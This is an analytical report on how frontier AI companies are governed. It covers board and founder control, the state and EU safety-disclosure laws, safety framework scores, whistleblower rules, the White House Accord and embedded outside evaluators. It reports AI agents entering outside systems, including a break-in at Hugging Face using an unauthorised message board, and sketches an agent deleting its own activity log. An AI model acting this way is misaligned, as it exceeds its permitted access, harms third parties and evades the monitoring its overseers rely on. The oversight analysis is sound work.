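xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In June SpaceX sold shares to the public and listed on Nasdaq. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, gives Musk about 82% of the votes after the sale. His Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board on their own. At Anthropic that power belongs to the trust, and at SpaceX to the chief executive.

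Musk is also harder to remove than Zuckerberg. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive and chair, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, and he controls the Class B vote. SpaceX's directors therefore lack the formal power to dismiss him, a power that Meta's directors have over Zuckerberg but would hesitate to use. *Letter to SpaceX re*, by the public pension fund managers Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, described this protection as "virtually unheard of" at other large American companies.

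SpaceX uses the exemptions that Meta declines. The Standard's *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* reported that it needs only an audit committee of independent directors. Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* reported that one director, Antonio Gracias, runs an investment firm whose subsidiaries signed three AI infrastructure leases with xAI-linked companies, worth about $20.2 billion in total. A long pause in AI development could reduce demand for such equipment, so Gracias is poorly placed to judge whether a pause is necessary.

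SpaceX shareholders could hardly bring a safety proposal like those at Meta. A group must own 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, and hold them for at least six months. It must also solicit holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold about 18% of the votes, so the group would have to ask Musk for support. According to Sen, Kerber and McGee, the Texas rule also allows a stake of $1 million instead of 3%, but SpaceX does not mention this alternative in its prospectus.

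Suing is also difficult. SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information. A shareholder must overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Directors who simply never asked about dangerous capabilities would probably be safer under Texas law than under Delaware's *Marchand* ruling. SpaceX's bylaws also bar class actions and jury trials in shareholders' disputes, although the company warns that courts may not enforce every provision.

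These limits do not stop regulators or injured members of the public from suing. SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could attract regulators' attention and damage its reputation, according to askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The company had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, some of which could come from complaints about sexualised images that Grok generated. Managers evidently knew of the risk, but the filing does not show whether any director tried to have the modes withdrawn.

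### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind's founders wanted a mission guardian before OpenAI existed. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board. *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a contract signed before the purchase would give this board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google did not publish the board's membership, so outsiders had no way to tell whether it could exercise that control.

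DeepMind's leaders then negotiated for years for more legal independence. They discussed a structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google turned them down, and DeepMind told its staff in the spring of 2021 that the talks were over, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. DeepMind had a weak bargaining position because it lost £477 million in 2019 and relied on Google to cover its costs, and Google had little reason to give up control of research it was paying for.

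Google also tried an outside council, announcing an eight-member panel on 26 March 2019 to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the panel nine days after announcing it. Employees also defeated a governance arrangement at OpenAI in 2023.

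Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023 and now relies on internal councils. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, has co-chaired it. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led a second council on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's safety framework, a review of a dangerous model works roughly as follows:

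1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and compare the results with warning thresholds.
2. If the model reaches a threshold, they add safeguards and write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.
3. A governance body, such as one of the two councils or a compliance council at Google, reviews the safety case before general release.

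The councils' members know more about the technology than most boards could, but they work for the company whose product they are judging. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Pichai could stop a release that Hassabis wanted, or press for one that Hassabis thought premature. Pichai answers to Alphabet's directors and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together could replace those directors. An objection to a release can therefore go to several people outside the laboratory, but all of them are responsible for Alphabet's profits.

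### Whether clear authority is worth the risk

If Meta or SpaceX releases a dangerous model, the public knows who made the final decision, whereas a release decision at OpenAI may involve managers, a committee and two overlapping boards. Large companies can also pay for safety work and survive a delay. Meta earned $83 billion in operating profit in 2025, and SpaceX expected to raise about $74 billion from its listing, partly to expand its AI computing.

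A founder with a majority of votes can also accept losses that would get another chief executive fired. Suppose a three-month delay would reduce Meta's value by $10 billion. Zuckerberg would bear about $1.4 billion of that, but no investor could dismiss him for it. Hart and Zingales proposed unequal votes as protection against "amoral drift" for this sort of reason. Some investors prefer the arrangement for commercial reasons. Joel Shulman, whose fund holds SpaceX shares, told Sen and colleagues that he would "rather have him [Musk] making these decisions".

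The same protection covers a founder who wants to move quickly. If Zuckerberg thought a three-month delay was unnecessary, his directors could argue with him, but he could replace them. CII (2026), an association of large investors, objected that SpaceX's special voting rights have no time limit, so they could last long after investors have lost confidence in Musk's judgment. Epstein, in *Public Company, Private Control*, accepts that founders like Musk sometimes earn investors' tolerance, but wants SpaceX's directors to challenge management when necessary. Directors have little reason to do that if they owe their seats to Musk.

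Zuckerberg argues that legal liability makes companies careful, and Meta's record gives him some support. Besides the settlement over children, shareholders who accused Meta's directors of failing to oversee Zuckerberg on privacy obtained a $190 million settlement in November 2025, according to PRI. But lawsuits come after the harm, and they give a company much less reason to prevent a catastrophe whose damage it could never pay for.

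Mission guardians address that weakness only if they can block a release. OpenAI's safety committee has formally asked for two delays, so it is at least using its power. The public record doesn't show anyone outside management at Meta or SpaceX with a comparable power. That favours having guardians, even though OpenAI's first attempt failed and Anthropic's trustees would need to act through the board.

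### Safer conduct under either form

The public record does not show that companies with guardians behave more safely. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have guardians, entered outsiders' systems in 2026, and so did agents from Google and Meta, which do not. Companies of both kinds have delayed models. Anthropic already had its trust when it dropped its pledge to pause, while Meta held back Muse without one. The complaints about Grok count against xAI, but they concern a product with deliberately loose filters, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have chosen not to sell such a product whatever their governance structure.

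Five companies are too few to separate the effect of a guardian from the other differences between them. OpenAI and Anthropic created guardians because their founders already worried about AI, so any careful conduct by these companies might come from the founders' views. Both companies also test some of the most capable agents, which gives those agents more opportunities to cause trouble.

Counting incidents would not answer the question, because companies disclose them unevenly, as OpenAI and Meta did in 2026. If one company published eight of its ten serious incidents and another published three of its twenty, the first would appear more than twice as dangerous despite having half as many incidents.

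Comparing a company with itself before and after a change in structure would remove some of these differences. xAI's loss of benefit status in 2024 allows this comparison in principle. But Musk controlled the company before and after the change, and Grok became far more capable in the same period, so a rise in complaints could be due to Grok's new capabilities rather than the company's weaker duty.

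## Laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices

Outsiders cannot fairly compare AI companies' safety records while each company decides which incidents to publish. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that limit this choice. Under the three state laws, a company writes and publishes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking the framework or lying about it. The European rules regulate more of how a company decides to release a model.

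### The three state laws

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must do four main things:

1. Publish a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and manage the risks of using models internally. They must review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons.
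2. Publish a transparency report before or at the release of each new model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
3. Send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
4. Report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

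A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime on its own, or evading control.

New York and Illinois adopted much of the same wording. New York did so in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act before it took effect. The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

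| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours, on the same test |
| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
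| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million. At its recent rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Only the state attorneys general can sue for these penalties.

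Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have access to technical expertise in AI safety and no financial interest in the company, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and without taking notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

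Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act's audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audits check whether a company complies with the Act and with its own framework, not whether that framework is adequate. A company that promises three days of testing and does them could pass the audit even if the model needed three weeks of testing.

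### Incidents the laws leave out

A "critical safety incident" is narrower than it sounds. In all three states it means one of four things:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

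If a loss of control causes only property damage, California's statute covers it only when the damage amounts to a catastrophe. Quiroz-Gutierrez summarised the rule more broadly, as covering loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages".

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack caused no reported deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion of damage, so it could count only as deception. A regulator could argue that it does, because the agents used an unauthorised message board and the test they were taking was meant to measure hacking, not evasion of OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI could reply that the agents hid nothing, or that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

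Even if OpenAI reported the attack to the state, the report would be exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated. Confidential reports also don't alert other companies. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which a confidential report to the state would not have done.

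The transparency reports would not have covered the main models involved either. SB 53 requires a report when a company makes a model available to others, and OpenAI had no plan to release several of the research models it had been training. The quarterly summaries cover internal use, but only the state sees them.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", generally models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that these duties apply to five to 15 companies worldwide. The Act lets the European Commission fine such a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent revenue rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion.

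Companies can comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI. Under its safety chapter, a release works roughly as follows:

1. The company defines measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached, and says which it will accept.
2. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and adds a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail.
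3. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withhold the model.
4. Before selling the model, it sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion, and how it made the decision to proceed.

The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best results.

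The Code divides responsibility for risk among five levels of a company. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the first level as whoever supervises the managers, which may be a separate independent council, and the second as the top managers. In an American company, those are roughly the board of directors and the senior executives. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the people in charge must also have appropriate resources. OpenAI could name its Safety and Security Committee as the independent council, but that committee has no known staff of its own and might struggle to show that it has enough resources.

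### Duties that reach directors

SB 53 mentions directors only in its rules on employees' reports. Large developers must share anonymous internal reports of danger, along with the developers' responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Illinois has the same rule, but New York's Act does not mention directors.

A board might never read the documents that the other state duties require. Directors do not have to approve the framework, see the quarterly summary of internal risks or hear of an incident that the company reports to the state. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the company decides whether those involve the board. The Illinois auditor must assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to apply the framework. The Act does not require the auditor to report to the directors, although they could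 read the findings on the company's website.

The European Code involves the board more directly by making it partly responsible for risk. The company's report to the AI Office must also describe how it decided to proceed, so if the directors never discussed a release, the company would have to explain who did.

The state laws may affect American boards indirectly, through directors' duty of oversight under Delaware law, because a company that breaks its own safety framework now also breaks California law. If engineers skip a promised test, the directors have no way to learn of it, and the model later does serious damage, shareholders would have a stronger claim that the board failed to monitor a central legal risk. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise directors to ask for regular reports on whether the company is following its framework, even though SB 53 does not require them to.

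### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model was the first OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk.

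OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the framework required the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

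The Midas Project argued that the high cyber rating alone triggered the safeguards, which would make their absence a breach. Under OpenAI's interpretation, whether there was a breach depends on the model's autonomy. OpenAI said that its tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

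Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Companies need some room to interpret their own documents, but when a company first gives its interpretation on release day, it is hard to tell whether that interpretation is just an excuse.

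SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. Even if OpenAI acted in good faith, a court would therefore have to decide what the framework required.

As far as the public record shows, no one has asked a court to do so. The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the Midas Project cannot sue for the penalties itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns break-ins by the company's agents. OpenAI cited its advisory group's judgment but did not say whether its directors or the Safety and Security Committee knew of the disputed interpretation before the release.

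A similar dispute today might turn on OpenAI's narrower Frontier Governance Framework, which promises less than the Preparedness Framework.

### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how much 12 companies had committed to in their safety frameworks. It scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

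The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These are the results for the companies in the earlier cases:

| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% |

The two companies with mission guardians scored well above the other three on governance. That is some evidence that they plan their oversight more carefully, or at least write more of it down.

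Most companies scored zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% on that item, and no other company scored more than 25%. Seven of the 12 also scored zero for internal audit, meaning staff who check that colleagues follow the rules. The frameworks often left unclear who could make or veto the final decision.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion. It would reach 54% overall, 75% on governance, and only 39% on methods for measuring risk, so weak governance is easier to fix than weak risk measurement.

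The study scores companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that writes little would score badly. A careless company could also score well by making promises it does not keep. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had promised. The researchers scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. They deliberately set a demanding standard for a young industry. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which dropped its pledge to pause.

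Broader scorecards can produce different rankings. The version of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index that the study describes uses 33 indicators in six areas, and such indexes also count work such as safety research and the documents published with each model. That index ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. A broad index gives companies credit for what they have done, but a company that publishes a lot of research may look safer than its binding commitments justify.

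### Protection for employees who report dangers

Staff who see a danger may be the only people able to correct a misleading document. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. A developer cannot use contracts to forbid these reports, but these protections do not cover staff who go to a journalist.

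If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order temporary relief during the case and make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a safety team is covered, but one who notices something alarming while working on an unrelated product may not be. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation, but may not if the danger she sees is legal.

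Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 53 already contains this requirement, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as an Illinois improvement on California's law. If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. Such a rule might have reassured Ilya Sutskever, who feared Sam Altman's reaction to his memos in 2023. But complaints about an executive's honesty are covered only if they concern a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

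Illinois's SB 315 gives employees similar protection but no right to sue under the Act itself, so a worker would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, contrasts this with California, where covered employees can bring their own retaliation cases. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would bar retaliation against staff who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law. It would help most in states like New York, whose AI law does not protect whistleblowers.

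### Deadlines and the speed of development

California's 15-day deadline is short compared with the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically stays in first place. It is harder to determine when the 15 days begin. OpenAI's security staff learned on 27 June that agents were using an unauthorised message board, and the break-in at Hugging Face started on 11 July. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 27 June, California's deadline would have been 12 July, the day after the break-in started. Under the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois, the deadline would have been 30 June, 11 days before the break-in.

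OpenAI, however, says it understood what had happened only on 20 July, and it told the public the next day. If the deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI met even the shorter one. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, even if no one has put those facts together. That could discourage a company from leaving warnings scattered among its teams. But it is doubtful that a message board alone would count as a critical safety incident.

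The regular duties are slower. If an employee sends an anonymous warning just after a quarterly report to the directors, the directors may not see it for three months. The leading model could change about seven times before the annual review of a safety framework, and even more times before the first Illinois audits. The delay matters less for an audit of lasting procedures, such as who can stop a test, than for an audit of a particular model.

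A company can publish its transparency report at the moment it releases a model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before the release. An outsider who finds a flaw can only ask for the model to be withdrawn. In the European system, the AI Office should at least receive its report before the model goes on sale.

### Whether disclosure rewards vague promises

Penalties for breaking safety commitments give companies a reason to commit to less. Suppose one developer writes that it will stop training if a model can break into a bank's network, and another writes that it "may consider appropriate measures". If both developers' models gain this ability and both keep training, California can fine the first for breaking its own framework, while the second has acted legally.

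Some companies' behaviour fits this pattern. xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out, and Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. Anthropic, like OpenAI, published a separate compliance framework. Stelling and colleagues considered Anthropic's, published in December 2025, less comprehensive than its existing policy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice, change it when needed and be honest about it.

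SB 53 cannot have caused most of the vagueness in companies' safety frameworks, because companies were already writing vague ones before it took effect. The law also requires a company that weakens its framework to publish the change and its reasons, so reporters and investors can question them. But this requirement does not expose companies that never made firm commitments, because they have none to withdraw.

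The European Code deals with the problem better because it requires measurable risk levels. CSET notes that companies still choose how much risk to accept but cannot freely adjust that level just before a release. New York requires frameworks to describe safety practices "in detail" and lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write further reporting rules. The office could require each company to name the person or committee that can stop a release, and a vague promise would not meet that requirement.

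## Outside auditors, board committees and staff warnings, September to November 2026

Directors who do not want to rely on managers for all their information can turn to internal auditors, who can check colleagues' work and report to the board, to outside assessors, who can examine models and records, and to employees, who can describe what they have seen. In September 2026 the leading AI companies promised to use auditors more, first in public pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI and then in an accord with President Donald Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI announced most of their contracts with outside evaluators in October and November. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, at least two of whom had worked closely with outside evaluators.

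### What auditors and employees can tell a board

Internal auditors are most useful to a board when managers cannot easily punish them. In many large companies, the head of internal audit reports to a committee of directors, which has a say in appointing and dismissing that person. AI companies rarely describe anything similar. Seven of the 12 safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for internal audit.

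In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry from head of its preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, to a job on AI reasoning, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI said he would still work on safety, and there is no public evidence that it moved him because of anything he had reported. But a head of internal audit would normally have had the directors' protection against such a move.

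Outside assessors can read records that a director would not know to ask for. The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. For the first review, METR (2025) read the unredacted report and another Anthropic team's draft critique of it, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages Anthropic had withheld from the public version and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

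These assessors have few people and little time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack on site at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

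Employees are often the first to learn of a danger, but they have the most to lose by reporting it. In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. The next month whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had prevented staff from warning the authorities and made them waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards. OpenAI responded that its policy protected such reports and that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*.

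### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

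1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from entering outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
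4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and from both the internal and outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Suppose monitoring software flags an agent that has deleted part of its own activity log, and an engineer closes the alert as a glitch. The internal team, which rechecks a sample of closed alerts, notices that nobody explained the deletion and reopens the case. The outside auditor tests whether that team usually catches such mistakes, perhaps by planting a few. The board committee hears directly from both, so an executive who wants to continue training cannot keep the news from the directors.

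The accord's commitments fit on one page and leave most of the details to the companies. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but for now each can decide how much an auditor must examine and what makes one independent. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

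None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings or sets a deadline for telling the committee about a problem. The auditor assesses the controls but has no power to stop a training run or a release. The committee must make sure the company fixes problems. At OpenAI, that could mean halting a release, which its safety committee already has the power to do. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Elon Musk's shares let him elect most of the directors, so committee members could be formally independent and still owe their seats to him.

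The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time". The law firm Crowell & Moring points out that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the same principles, and that California enacted laws this autumn to validate AI auditors.

If a company advertised audits that never took place, a state attorney general could still accuse it of misleading the public. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing. A board that ignored an auditor's warning would also be in a worse position under Delaware's duty of oversight than one that received no warning, because the warning would be on record.

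OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced contracts with outside evaluators. OpenAI said its contracts supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is unclear whether Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia have appointed auditors or changed their board committees since signing. Meta already had a board committee overseeing generative AI. Google DeepMind relied on councils of employees, which could serve as an internal check but not as an outside auditor or a committee of independent directors.

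### Employee-level access at Anthropic

On 12 September, before the accord, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to embed evaluators with access close to an employee's. Anthropic said the evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In the talks that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic became more open as its talks went on.

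On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

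Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. This improves on earlier practice in the industry. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), evaluators who tested OpenAI's models before release under a confidentiality agreement in 2025 needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to remove a reference to differences between a draft paper and the published version. METR complied and said its conclusions had not changed.

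Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works on these terms and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

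Before METR, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic will pay for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be independent of the developer and should not, for instance, receive funding from it. Accenture would not meet the condition on funding, though Anthropic acknowledges that the rules on this are unsettled.

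### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its contracts on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and Transluce study how AI models misbehave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it works. The table compares these contracts with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and company | What it will examine | Who pays | What it may publish |
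|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR takes no payment | Its own findings, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model tests and simulated attacks | Anthropic | Less than METR |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | METR takes no payment | Unclear |
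| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their safeguards | Unclear | Two reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | A report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

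Apollo Research's project is the largest of those for which OpenAI's assessors have announced both staff and length. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, compared with at most 18 person-days for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack on site.

Apollo will see relevant code, data and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

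*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that staff switched off a monitor for three days during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap, subject to redactions. If it cannot see the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm information and explain how this limits its conclusions.

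Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's restrictions. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will start in early December and stay for six weeks. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

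Under Transluce's terms, the board gets more information than the public does. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive the full, unredacted findings, including anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can also take disputes over access to the committee. This could give directors evidence written without managers' involvement, if the committee has the time and expertise to use it.

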